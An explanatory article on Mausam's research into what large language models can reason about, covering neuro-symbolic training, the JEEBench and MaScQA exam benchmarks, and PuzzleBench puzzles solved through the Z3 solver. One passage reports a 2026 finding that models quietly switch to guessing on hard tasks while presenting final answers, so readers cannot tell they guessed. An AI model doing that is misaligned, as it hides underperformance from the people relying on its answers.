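# Mausam on what large language models can and cannot do

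## Who Mausam is and what he argued before ChatGPT

Mausam, who uses a single name, is a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington. He works on artificial intelligence, mostly on programs that read text, answer questions or make plans. Since 2023 he has often spoken to researchers and television audiences about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He draws on his own group's tests, including a set of Indian engineering entrance exam questions. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he had argued that neural networks are good at learning from data but still need help from explicit symbols and rules.

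Mausam began his AI research in planning. His doctorate at the University of Washington, which he finished in 2007 under Daniel Weld, dealt with machines whose actions take time, overlap and may not turn out as intended. The usual mathematical tool for such problems is the Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability and the reward or penalty of every outcome. A planning program then searches for the course of action with the best expected total. In the classic version, a person writes the whole model in advance.

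He then spent six years on the Washington faculty working with Oren Etzioni on open information extraction, which turns ordinary sentences into facts that a machine can look up. In *India has problems that the West does not have* (2019), he explained the idea to Jayadevan with the sentence "After defeating Lakers, Sonics are now the top dogs of NBA". A good system extracts the fact that the Sonics defeated the Lakers, and can then answer who beat the Lakers. "Open" means that nobody has to list the permitted relations first. A 2012 paper from this project won a ten-year test-of-time award in 2022 from the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body.

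Mausam moved back to IIT Delhi in 2013, the year he dates the "AI revolution" from. In AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Mausam* (2024), he recalled that when he started out, people in AI thought of neural networks as "black magic", unpredictable and hard to reproduce. He had little training in them and, like nearly everybody else, had to learn. He was the founding head of IIT Delhi's Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence from 2020 to 2023, became a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2024, and was a visiting researcher at Bloomberg in New York from July 2024 to July 2025. His CV, *Curriculam Vitae of Mausam*, lists his rank in the 1997 IIT entrance examination as 11th out of about 150,000 candidates. That examination was the forerunner of the one his group later tested LLMs on.

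### Next words, solvers and scores

An LLM produces text one piece at a time, each a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A program picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the network on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its billions of internal weights so that the piece that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. Then they usually train it further to follow instructions. Reasoning models, widely available since late 2024, write out a long chain of working before they answer, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. But they produce this working by the same procedure, and nothing in that procedure forces the final answer to agree with the facts or with the rules of a puzzle.

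A symbolic solver is a much older kind of program that searches for an answer satisfying a set of exactly stated rules. Given a Sudoku, it tries a digit, works out what that digit rules out elsewhere, and backs up when it reaches a dead end. If it was built correctly and has enough time, it either returns a grid that obeys every rule or establishes that no such grid exists. But the rules must be right and in a form the program accepts, so a photograph of a puzzle or a description of one in English has to be translated first. The search can also become hopelessly slow as problems grow. An LLM may well get every puzzle in a test right, but unlike a solver's search, its way of producing text does not guarantee that it will get the next one right.

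Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A score is the share of those problems that a system got right under the conditions of the test. It may not carry over to other problems, as Mausam's group found with Sudoku. In *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*, Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) tested a leading neural Sudoku solver that had learned from solved grids without ever being given the rules. It was right on 96% of puzzles with exactly one solution. It was right on less than 25% of puzzles with several solutions, though one would have expected these to be easier, if anything, because any of the solutions would have counted.

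The reason is easiest to see in a single row. Suppose two cells are empty, the digits 4 and 7 are missing, and either order leads to a legal grid. If the training data contain both orders equally often, the first cell holds a 4 in half of the examples and a 7 in the other half. Write *p* for the probability that the network gives to 4 in that cell. Training then minimises −½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*), and the minimum lies at *p* = ½. The same happens in the second cell. This network fills in all its cells at once, each independently of the others, so if it draws digits at random it writes 4 and 4 a quarter of the time and 7 and 7 another quarter. Half its answers break the rule, although every example it learned from obeyed it. If it takes the likeliest digit instead, it faces a tie in both cells and nothing to coordinate them. (Nandwani and colleagues make the argument with two cells that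 hold 0 or 1, but the arithmetic is the same.)

This result is not about LLMs. An LLM writes its digits in sequence, so the second can depend on the first. After writing a 4, it can give nearly all its probability to the 7. Nandwani and colleagues point this out in a footnote and set such models aside. A weaker limitation still applies to LLMs, because giving the right digit nearly all the probability does not guarantee it. In a full-size grid, an early digit can also look legal but make the puzzle impossible to finish, which may become clear only forty cells later. A solver routinely backtracks at that point, but a model does so only if it has learned to.

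A second Sudoku paper shows what a stated rule buys. Nandwani, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Models for Output-Space Invariance in Combinatorial Problems*, write the whole game as one line:

Nbr(c₁, c₂) → Neq(Value(c₁), Value(c₂))

In sudoku, neighbouring cells, meaning those that share a row, column or box, must have different values, whatever the size of the grid. A person who can solve a small puzzle can usually attempt a larger one. But the networks of the time, if trained on 9×9 grids, had only nine possible outputs for each cell, so they could not attempt a 16×16 grid, which needs sixteen symbols. The group redesigned the network to give a yes-or-no output for every pairing of a cell with a digit, so that a larger grid only required more of these outputs. This worked but used a lot of memory, and someone still had to specify which cells were neighbours.

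### The case for symbols

In February 2019 Mausam gave a talk in Bangalore called "The Need for Symbols within Deep Learning", and he gave it again that September. His CV lists only the title, venue and date, so the interview with Jayadevan, published the same month as the first talk, is a better guide to his thinking. In it he made a practical complaint, that deep learning is "compute-hungry and data-hungry". His group had the computers but could not pay for a hundred thousand labelled examples for every new task. "There are no free lunches", he said, and anyone who lacks data needs something else. He proposed using human experts, who can tell the system which features matter or which combinations of outputs make no sense.

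Two years later his claim was broader. In the abstract of *The Promise of Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2021), a talk he gave in several places between 2020 and 2022, Mausam observes that most modern AI systems are entirely neural. He reports a general belief that end-to-end learning from data is enough for most tasks, without any background knowledge of the subject. He sets out to show the value of "symbolic features, constraints, and representations inside deep learning systems". He was proposing to add symbolic methods to neural networks, not to return to hand-written programs. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as combining neural representations and learning with symbolic representations and reasoning. In the interview with AIhub, Mausam says that each side makes up for the weaknesses of the other.

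In one version of the mixture, a network reads the picture of a half-filled Sudoku and a classical algorithm solves it. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks*, Agarwal, Shenoy and Mausam (2021) studied a longer process, in which the answer must also be produced as a picture.

Another version keeps the network and puts the rules into its training. An abstract can only promise an argument, and for this version the argument is in a joint paper, Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, in *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Ordinary training adjusts the weights *w* to make a measure of error, L(*w*), as small as possible. The group minimised

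L(*w*) + Σ λₖ hₖ(*w*)

instead, where hₖ(*w*) adds up how badly the network breaks rule *k* across the training examples and λₖ is the price of breaking it. Training alternates between two steps. In one the weights move so as to reduce the total; in the other the price of each rule rises for as long as the network goes on breaking it.

In his 2023 course, Mausam used *Deep Learning With Constraints*, a set of slides by his doctoral student Yatin Nandwani. The slides describe a task in which a network labels names with types such as "politician" or "musician". The rules come from a hierarchy in which every musician is an artist and every artist is a person. The ordinary network broke the rules 22,715 times when trained on 5% of the data, and still broke them 22,359 times when trained on all of it. When the rules were included in training, with only 5% of the data, violations fell to 25 in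 one of the deck's tables and 186 in another, and the accuracy score rose from 68.6 to about 80.

This result strongly supports Mausam's position, because a few rules helped a great deal while more data did almost nothing. Another result in the same slides is more mixed. On a task that asks who did what to whom in a sentence, increasing the data from 1% to 10% cut the ordinary network's violations from 19,317 to 10,570 without any rules. Adding the rules at 10% brought them down only to 6,140. So data can teach a network some rules, and training with rules makes violations rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Eliminating them requires enforcing the rules on the finished output, which is slow. On a third task, Nandwani reports a running time of 2,895 seconds when the rules are enforced at the end and 115 seconds when they are built into training.

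These papers contain two arguments. The first is that labelled data are expensive, so it makes sense to use what experts know. LLMs made this argument much weaker, since they learn mostly from ordinary unlabelled text and can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples. The second argument is about guarantees, and it applies no matter how much data there is. None of the networks in these papers was an LLM, and all of them were tiny by later standards, so the papers cannot settle how often a large model breaks a rule. They do explain why someone with this background would want to measure that.

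Mausam still held this position in July 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. In the abstract of *Neural Models with Symbolic Representations for Perceptuo-Reasoning Tasks*, he wrote that deep networks had "revolutionized perceptual AI" while symbolic representations remained "the model of choice for pure reasoning problems". The abstract does not mention LLMs. Belle and Marcus also defend symbolic methods in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a later and more combative paper. They reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" and find that large models still struggle persistently with reliable symbolic reasoning.

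### What is on the public record

Mausam often speaks in public, but little of it is in print. Mausam's CV lists more than a hundred invited talks since 2004 and 22 broadcasts and podcasts between 2014 and 2025, several of them in Hindi. Most entries consist of a title, a place and a date, but Nandwani links to a video of a tutorial on neuro-symbolic AI that the two of them gave in 2021. The NeurIPS page for Mausam's workshop talk of December 2022, given a few days after ChatGPT came out, has a blank abstract.

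A title establishes only the subject and date. In 2024 Mausam recorded a podcast called "Are LLMs the Answer to Everything", a title that would fit a yes, a no or a hedged answer. Interviews, remarks to the press and the abstracts he wrote for his talks are good evidence of his own views on LLMs. The experiments are in jointly written papers. JEEBench, the 2023 exam benchmark, has three authors, and its conclusions belong to all three. His students' slides and theses are weaker evidence of his views because the students wrote them, though he supervised the work and may agree with every line.

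## Exam questions as a test of reasoning

Undergraduates enter IIT Delhi by passing JEE Advanced, the IITs' entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Only about the top 250,000 candidates from an easier exam may take it. By 2023 LLMs were doing well on the usual reasoning benchmarks, so Mausam and two students at IIT Delhi built a harder one from this exam. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) introduced JEEBench, a set of 515 problems from the 2016 to 2023 exams, with 236 in mathematics, 156 in chemistry and 123 in physics. The group left out problems with diagrams because most models at the time read only text.

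In 110 of the problems, exactly one of four options is correct, and in 186 more than one may be. The other 219 ask for a number and offer no options, which makes guessing nearly hopeless. A program that answers at random scores about 10%, and the small open models in the test, Falcon and Alpaca, did no better. GPT-3 scored 12%, Google's PaLM 2 15%, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-4 31%.

The group then tried several ways to improve GPT-4's score. Chain-of-thought prompting, or asking the model to write its steps before the final answer, raised it to 35%. Adding a worked example to the prompt lowered it to 29%. Having GPT-4 criticise and revise its own solution didn't help either. The best method was self-consistency, which here meant sampling eight solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer.

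| Score on JEEBench (%) | Chemistry | Mathematics | Physics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 22.8 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4 | 42.3 | 21.2 | 35.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 46.8 | 28.0 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought and self-critique | 48.7 | 23.4 | 35.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought and self-consistency | 46.3 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 38.9 |

The best method scored 62% on problems with a single correct option but only 23% on those that ask for a decimal number. Some of that gap is luck, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The rest probably comes from arithmetic, where one slip makes the answer wrong and there are no options to check it against.

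### Where the solutions went wrong

A physics problem in the set, from the 2016 exam, shows what solving one involves. Light falls on a metal and knocks out electrons, and an experimenter measures the voltage that just stops them. The voltage is 2.0 volts for light with a wavelength of 0.3 micrometres and 1.0 volt for light of 0.4 micrometres. The solver must find Planck's constant, *h*, from these data, given the speed of light, *c*, and the charge of the electron, *e*.

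The solver first has to recall the right law. The energy of the light, *hc*/λ, pays for freeing the electron, *W*, and the rest is what the voltage has to stop:

*hc*/λ = *W* + *eV*

Then the law has to fit the situation. Nobody has said what *W* is, but it is the same in both measurements, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

*hc*(1/λ₁ − 1/λ₂) = *e*(*V*₁ − *V*₂)

The rest is arithmetic. The right-hand side is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and *c* times the difference in brackets is 2.5 × 10¹⁴ per second, so *h* is 6.4 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The options also include the textbook value of Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴, so a model that simply outputs the memorized value gets the question wrong.

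Arora and colleagues read 100 of GPT-4's solutions and recorded what went wrong. In 34, GPT-4 failed to recall a concept or fact that the problem needed. In 15, it had the right concept but turned it into the wrong equation, which they call a grounding error. In 30, it made an algebra or arithmetic mistake, and in one it misread the problem. Only 20 solutions were flawless, but another eight reached the right answer despite an error, so a score based on final answers somewhat overstated how well GPT-4 was reasoning.

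Mausam co-wrote a second exam benchmark, *MaScQA* (Zaki, Jayadeva and colleagues, 2023), with materials scientists at IIT Delhi. It contains 650 questions on materials from GATE, the national exam for master's and doctoral courses. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting scored 62.6%, GPT-3.5 about 38% and the open model LLaMA-2-70B 24%. Scores again depended heavily on the form of the question. GPT-4 got 93% on questions that required matching two lists and 39% on numerical questions without options.

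Chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference here. GPT-4 scored 61.4% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The errors suggest that this is because asking for more steps doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks or has backwards. Zaki and colleagues attributed about 72% of GPT-4's 243 wrong answers to a wrong concept or fact and 28% to calculation. In one question, a material expanded equally in two directions and differently in the third, and GPT-4 counted the expansion in the third direction twice and the expansion shared by the other two only once.

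The 72% needs some care, though. Where a solution contained both kinds of error, the group counted only the conceptual one. They also counted every error on purely factual questions as conceptual, which is reasonable but pushes the figure up. On the questions that involve a calculation, the conceptual share was about 60%. They proposed training models on materials literature and connecting them to a calculator. (Mausam's group later took the idea of outside programs much further, with the search puzzles of FCoReBench.)

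GPT-4 did better on this exam than most candidates do. It averaged 42.7% of the marks on the metallurgy papers of 2020 to 2022. The average candidate got about 28%, and the pass mark was between 46 and 49. The comparison is rough, because the group left out the ten general aptitude questions in each paper.

### Knowing when to leave a blank

JEE Advanced punishes wrong answers. On a question with one correct option, the right answer earns 3 marks, a wrong one costs 1 and a blank gets 0. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering is worth

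3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1

marks on average, which is positive when *p* is above 25%. A blind guess among four options breaks exactly even, so a student who can rule out just one option should guess.

Questions with several correct options penalize errors much more heavily. Marking the complete set earns 4 marks and marking an incomplete one earns 1 mark per correct option, but including any wrong option scores −2. Suppose a student is certain that A and B are correct and D is not, but is unsure about C. Marking C raises the score from 2 to 4 if C is correct and lowers it from 4 to −2 if C is wrong, so the student should mark it only if at least 75% sure.

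Arora and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not account for this risk even when the prompt explained the marking scheme. So they sampled eight solutions, treated the share that chose an option as GPT-4's confidence in it, and marked the option only if that share passed a threshold. This lost some marks that GPT-4 would have earned, but it avoided more in penalties.

The thresholds that worked best were 12.5% for questions with one correct option and 75% for those with several. The first has no effect, because when eight solutions each choose one of four options, the most popular option gets at least two votes, or 25%. So GPT-4 did best by always answering those questions, and caution helped only on questions with several correct options. The 75% threshold also matches the student's calculation above, which suggests that agreement among GPT-4's solutions was a fairly good guide to whether they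 were right.

### "Almost there"

ChatGPT had earlier scored below zero on JEE Advanced, solving only 11 questions across the two papers, according to Free Press Journal's *AI powered 'ChatGPT' scores negative marks in JEE Advanced exam*. In October 2023, the Hindustan Times article *AI takes JEE (advanced) test, does well* (Butani, 2023) reported that GPT-4 had done as well as candidates between the 80th and 90th percentiles, which was still short of an IIT seat. Butani quotes the student Daman Arora as saying "It's almost there" and mentions Mausam as the person who oversaw the research.

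Arora gave GPT-4's score as about 35%, which is its chain-of-thought result; with self-consistency it scored 38.9%. The exam is hard enough that 35% beats four candidates in five, and in 2025 a candidate could qualify with 74 marks out of 360, or about 21%.

Arora soon turned out to be right. In mid-2025 ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, ran several reasoning models on that year's exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 336.2 marks out of 360, according to Outlook Business' *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank*, while the best human candidate scored 332. Claude Opus 4 got 314.4 and OpenAI's o4-mini-high 308.4. In a test covered by NDTV, a student, Anushka Aashvi, gave OpenAI's o3 each question in a new chat, without web search or coding tools, and it scored 327.

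The same models scored much lower in other tests on the same exam. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, gave models screenshots of 1,460 questions from 2019 to 2025, in English and Hindi. The abstract reports scores of 77–84% for GPT-5 and the two Gemini 2.5 models on the 2025 questions, but the paper's results table shows 77–80%. Under the official marking scheme, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 254 marks, 82 fewer than in ByteDance's test, and o3 got 240, 87 fewer than in Aashvi's. Hindi may explain some of the difference, but GPT-5 answered only the English version correctly in 7% of question pairs and only the Hindi version in 3.6%. Reading everything from screenshots may explain more. Models beat the top candidate in one test and not in another, but in both tests the leading models scored far above the qualifying mark and well above GPT-4's 2023 result.

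The results published in 2026 still use the 2025 exam. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the Indian coaching company PhysicsWallah, reports accuracies of 96.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 93.7% for GPT-5 Mini. Mukherjee and Ghosh reported about 80% and 71% for the same models. PhysicsWallah removed questions with pictures from its training data, and if it also removed them from the test, that would explain much of the difference. The startup GPAI advertised solutions worth 351 of 360 marks, according to Tribune's *GPAI Scores 351 of 360 in JEE Advanced 2025* (2026), but it was promoting its own product, and the answers had been public for a year.

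### Did the questions leak?

A model's high score on an exam could come partly from memorization, because coaching institutes publish full solutions to every exam paper and anything on the web can end up in a model's training text.

The usual defence is to test on an exam held after the model's "knowledge cutoff", the date at which its main training text ends, but this does not fully rule out leaked questions. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that companies often build several releases on one expensive pre-trained model and add newer data in the later stages of training. A question can therefore leak into any model released after it, whatever the model's official cutoff.

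Two of the 2025 results meet that stricter standard well. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, before the exam on 18 May, so they could hardly have trained on its questions. o3 scored 327 and o4-mini scored 308. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a less clear case, because Google released its final version in June.

Mukherjee and Ghosh's benchmark allows another check because it contains both old and new questions. If the models had relied heavily on memory, they should have done much worse on the 2025 paper. GPT-5 fell from 83.9% on the whole set to 79.5% on the 2025 paper, o3 from 77.4% to 72.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 81.2% to 77.4%. Drops of four or five points might reflect some leakage, or just a harder paper, but they are too small to account for a rise from under 40% to around 80%, even allowing for the differences between the two benchmarks.

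A better explanation is that developers now train models on problems of this sort. Rastogi and colleagues trained their own small model on about 100,000 questions from the company's question banks, none later than mid-2024. The model wrote a batch of solutions to each question, a program checked the final answers, and training then made the model more likely to produce the kinds of solution that had reached the right answer. This is as legitimate as a student spending two years at a coaching institute, but it means a high score now shows skill at a well-rehearsed kind of problem and is less informative about unfamiliar ones.

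### What outlasted GPT-4

The 40% ceiling applied to the models of 2023. The results on prompting also applied mostly to those models, since reasoning models write out their steps without being asked. The confidence threshold is much less useful now too, because a model that is usually right has few wrong answers to withhold. When Mukherjee and Ghosh applied it to the 2025 exam, a weak model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, went from −21 marks to 5. GPT-5 only went from 291 to 295 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 300, though Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 31.

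The trouble with self-critique has lasted longer. In 2023 GPT-4's score fell slightly when it revised its own work. Two years later Mukherjee and Ghosh showed GPT-5 its own wrong solutions and asked it to find and then fix the error in each. It corrected 5.2% of the solutions. But it often reached the right answer when it started again, so in most of these cases it had the knowledge it needed and seems to have been misled by the flawed solution.

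JEEBench contained no pictures, so it could not have revealed models' weakness in reading them. In one of Mukherjee and Ghosh's examples, o3 does the mathematics correctly but treats two pieces of glass as uniformly thick when the figure shows wedges. Aashvi, writing for Heltar, reports that o3 worked on a graph for more than nine minutes and got it wrong. She also reports that it failed to read a Vernier scale, a measuring device that Indian students learn to use at school.

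## Search problems, planning and outside solvers

In October 2023 Mausam began giving a talk called "My Experiments with Large Language Models". His CV lists it five times, from a workshop keynote in Bangalore that month to a lecture at IIT Bombay in June 2024. He also spoke on "Large Language Models with External Solvers" at a Microsoft academic summit that June. In 2025 he gave "Traditional AI/ML meets LLMs for Reasoning & Knowledge Tasks" in North Carolina, Buffalo and Bangalore. The CV gives only the titles of these talks. On his homepage, Mausam invites PhD students to work on "symbolic AI with large language models".

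The experiments behind this interest are in a joint paper that first appeared four months before the Microsoft talk. In *PuzzleBench*, Mittal, Kartik and colleagues (2024) tested LLMs on 31 kinds of search problem, first alone and then with a symbolic solver. The group later renamed the benchmark FCoReBench, and Mausam's CV dates the revised paper to March 2025. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

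### Puzzles that come in every size

The new name stands for "first-order combinatorial reasoning". A problem is combinatorial if its answer is one combination out of a great many, and first-order if the same rules apply to every size, as in Sudoku. Mittal and colleagues define such a problem by the inputs it allows, the outputs it allows, and the constraints that an input and its output must satisfy together. In Sudoku, the input is a partly filled *n* × *n* grid, the output is a full grid of the same size, and the constraints are the rules about rows, columns and boxes, plus the requirement that the given digits stay unchanged.

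As the grid grows, the search gets much larger even though the rules stay the same length. A 4×4 grid with eight empty cells can be filled in 65,536 (4⁸) ways, and a computer can try them all. A 9×9 grid with fifty empty cells can be filled in about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways. At least 24 of the 31 problems are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every instance as the instances get bigger. Solvers are still useful because they rule out huge numbers of combinations at a time, and because many practical instances are easier than the worst case.

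The group found its problems on Wikipedia and in puzzle publishers' catalogues. They rewrote the rules in their own words and left out each puzzle's name, so that models could not just recall what they had read about the puzzle. This can't have worked perfectly, since Sudoku is easy to recognise from its rules, and the group concedes that some of the material may have been in the models' training data. Each problem came with 15 solved examples and 20 to 50 test puzzles, which were usually larger than the examples.

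A large puzzle can have too many correct answers to list, so the group wrote a short program for each problem that checks whether a proposed answer obeys the rules. Checking an answer to these problems is much easier than finding one. Checking a finished Sudoku, for example, only requires looking for repeated digits and comparing the grid with the clues.

### One puzzle, step by step

A 4×4 Sudoku is enough to show the group's method. This one is made up for the purpose, in the benchmark's format, where 0 marks an empty cell:

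```
1 2 3 4
0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0
4 3 2 1
```

The LLM never sees this grid. It gets the rules in English, a description of the input and output formats, two solved examples and some information about the solver, a widely used program called Z3. Its job is to write a Python program that can take any Sudoku and state it in terms that Z3 accepts. The program reads *n* from the input, creates a variable *x*(*r*, *c*) for the cell in row *r* and column *c*, and then states the rules:

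- 1 ≤ *x*(*r*, *c*) ≤ *n* for every cell
- *x*(*r*, *c*) equals the given digit wherever the input is not 0
- the *n* variables in each row are all different
- the *n* variables in each column are all different
- the *n* variables in each box are all different

Z3 then looks for values that make all these statements true. In the first cell of the second row, the column rules out 1 and 4 and the box rules out 1 and 2, so the digit must be 3. The same reasoning gives 3 4 1 2 for the whole row and 2 1 4 3 for the next. The Python program turns these values back into a grid and writes it to a file. The program isn't specific to 4×4 grids, so it can handle a 16×16 grid without another call to the LLM.

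Suppose the LLM forgot the last rule. Four grids satisfy the other rules, and Z3 may return any of them, for instance one with 2 1 4 3 in the second row and 3 4 1 2 in the third. Every row and column of that grid is fine, but the top left box contains two 1s and two 2s, because Z3 correctly solved an incomplete set of rules.

The group uses the solved examples to catch this. They run the program on each example, and if the output is wrong, they show the LLM the example with the correct answer and ask for a new program. If the program crashes, they show the LLM the error message instead, and if Z3 runs out of time, they tell the LLM to make the program more efficient. After at most four rounds, they start again from scratch. They do five runs in all and keep the program that did best on the examples.

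A faulty program can pass an example by luck. If Z3 were equally likely to return any of the four grids above, a program without the box rule would pass that example one time in four, but it would pass seven such examples only one time in 16,384. In the experiments, accuracy stopped improving after seven examples.

GPT-4-Turbo's real mistakes were much like the invented one. Binairo is a puzzle in which no two rows and no two columns may be identical, and the model at first got that rule wrong. Another task was to find a group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, and the model wrongly added a rule that any point connected to a chosen point must be chosen too. It corrected both mistakes after feedback.

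### What the solver added

Mittal and colleagues compared this method with three others. In the first, the LLM answered the puzzle directly. In the second, it translated each puzzle separately into the solver's language. In the third, it wrote an ordinary program to solve the puzzles without a solver.

| Correct answers (%) | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 23.6 | 25.4 | 30.5 |
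| LLM translates each puzzle for the solver | 1.6 | 7.4 | 39.9 |
| LLM writes an ordinary program | 37.9 | 53.4 | 66.5 |
| LLM writes a program that calls the solver | 36.7 | 56.9 | 93.6 |

Random guessing scored 17.9%, so none of the models did very well alone. But the jump from 30.5% to 93.6% exaggerates what the solver contributed, because the two methods in which the LLM wrote a program had up to four rounds of feedback and five runs, while the LLM alone had one try. Without feedback or extra runs, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48.5% with ordinary programs and 60.5% with programs that called the solver, a gain of 12 points. With feedback and reruns, the solver added 27 points, apparently because a missing rule is easier to add to a list of rules than to a search procedure. The ordinary programs also tended to try every combination, which was often too slow.

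The second row of the table shows that attaching a solver does not guarantee a right answer. When GPT-4-Turbo translated puzzles one at a time, 38% of its attempts ran but gave a wrong answer. In another 13%, the model lost or garbled the solver's output when turning it back into text. The translations also get longer as the puzzles grow. On three puzzles that the group tested at several sizes, accuracy fell sharply with size for both this method and the LLM alone, but held up fairly well for the methods that used programs.

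With feedback and reruns, GPT-4-Turbo wrote perfect programs for 25 of the 31 problems, eight of them at the first attempt. It failed on the other six, including the Hamiltonian path problem, which asks for a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. The model couldn't express "there is a path" as a set of constraints, even with feedback. Mittal and colleagues think an average computer science student might struggle with this too.

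### Rules nobody writes down

PuzzleBench problems come with every rule written down, which is rare in ordinary planning. A family planning a holiday may state explicit constraints, such as a budget and vegetarian food, but they won't add that nobody can be in two cities at once or that they need a bed on the night they arrive. A solver that has only the stated constraints may return a plan that meets the budget and provides vegetarian food but includes nowhere to sleep.

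Mausam's group took up such problems in LRPLAN, which Karthikeyan, Dehlan, Mausam and Gupta presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. Its full title, as Mausam lists it, describes "a multi-agent collaboration" of language and reasoning models for planning with implicit and explicit constraints, where each agent is a model that does a particular part of the job. Unlike in PuzzleBench, both partners are neural networks. An LLM is useful here because it has read many accounts of holidays and may include a place to sleep even if the request doesn't mention one. But both partners can break a rule, so somebody still has to check the finished plan.

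### Checking instead of solving

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, would leave more of the work to the LLM and check its output. He and Mausam wrote two conference papers on planning together in 2007. ThinkND's *Soc(AI)ety Seminars, Part 6*, a summary of one of Kambhampati's talks, credits LLMs with "approximate omniscience", but "with nary a guarantee". In a 2024 interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Subbarao Kambhampati*, he recommends combining them with external verification. His proposal, LLM-Modulo, dates from February 2024, the same month as PuzzleBench. As Shaastra, IIT Madras's magazine, describes it, the LLM generates several possible answers and external verifiers check them.

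So both proposals take the final guarantee away from the LLM, but they differ over who does the searching. In PuzzleBench the LLM states the problem and the solver searches. In LLM-Modulo the LLM proposes answers, and the verifiers send back criticism of the bad ones so that it can try again. That works well if good answers are fairly common. Leaving the criticism aside, if each attempt has a probability *p* of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts is

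1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 97% of the time with *p* at 30%, but only 1% of the time with *p* at 0.1%. Real attempts are not independent, because good criticism can make the next one better, though a model may also repeat its mistake. An LLM's accuracy on these puzzles falls as they grow, so a verifier is most useful on the smaller ones and may reject every attempt on large ones.

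A verifier is more useful than a solver when the rules are incomplete. It can check the budget and train times and leave the choice of a pleasant town to the LLM, whereas a solver can use only the requirements that someone has expressed in its language. The two are also easy to combine. Mittal and colleagues used their checking programs only to score answers, but in a deployed system the same programs could stop wrong answers from reaching users.

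### Do stronger models still need a solver?

GPT-4-Turbo's score of 30.5% is poor evidence of what today's models can do. Mittal and colleagues asked it for the finished answer with no working, which makes a problem like Sudoku hard. A reasoning model can try a digit and go back if it leads to a contradiction, much as a solver does. On the standard logic benchmarks, a solver now adds very little to the best models' scores. If models keep improving, perhaps they will do the search themselves.

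Two results from 2026 suggest that this was not yet dependable. Petty (2026) found that models used less computation on hard tasks and switched from working out an algorithm and applying it to guessing. Petty calls this "quiet quitting". It is a bad way to fail because someone who reads only the final answer can't tell that the model guessed, whereas a solver that runs out of time returns no answer. But developers might be able to train this habit away, so the finding doesn't establish that the models were incapable of the work.

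The other result comes from Karasawa and Ichikawa's *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), which tested recent LLMs on Sudoku puzzles from Nikoli, a Japanese publisher whose catalogue PuzzleBench also drew on. The LLMs did poorly, but a specialised neural network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, did well, which is evidence against any claim that only a symbolic solver can handle such puzzles. Karasawa and Ichikawa note that LLMs can solve them by running code. They wanted to know what the models could do unaided, which is a fair scientific question, but a person who needs a timetable has no reason to forbid code. Models improved so quickly during 2026 that neither result is a safe guide to what the newest ones can do.

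The most impressive evidence for the objection comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, and it had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. AI systems produced a long, exact argument, the kind of work that PuzzleBench handed to a solver, so it is no longer plausible that neural models are in principle unable to do it.

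Lean's part was closer to that of Kambhampati's verifier. Because Lean checked the proof, readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it, but the model may not have needed Lean to find it. Lean also confirms only that the proof establishes the statement somebody typed in. People have to judge whether that statement really says VP ≠ VNP, and getting it wrong would be the same kind of mistake as leaving out the box rule. Success on one famous problem also doesn't show how often a model gets routine ones right, because a company can pay for as many attempts at a proof as it likes and publish the one that works. That success rate matters to a hospital that needs a valid staff rota every week.

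For work like the rota, a solver is worth using partly because it costs less. Once the LLM has written a correct program, Z3 can produce a new rota each week on an ordinary computer, with no further calls to the model. Having the model reason through every rota afresh would cost more and risk a new mistake each time.

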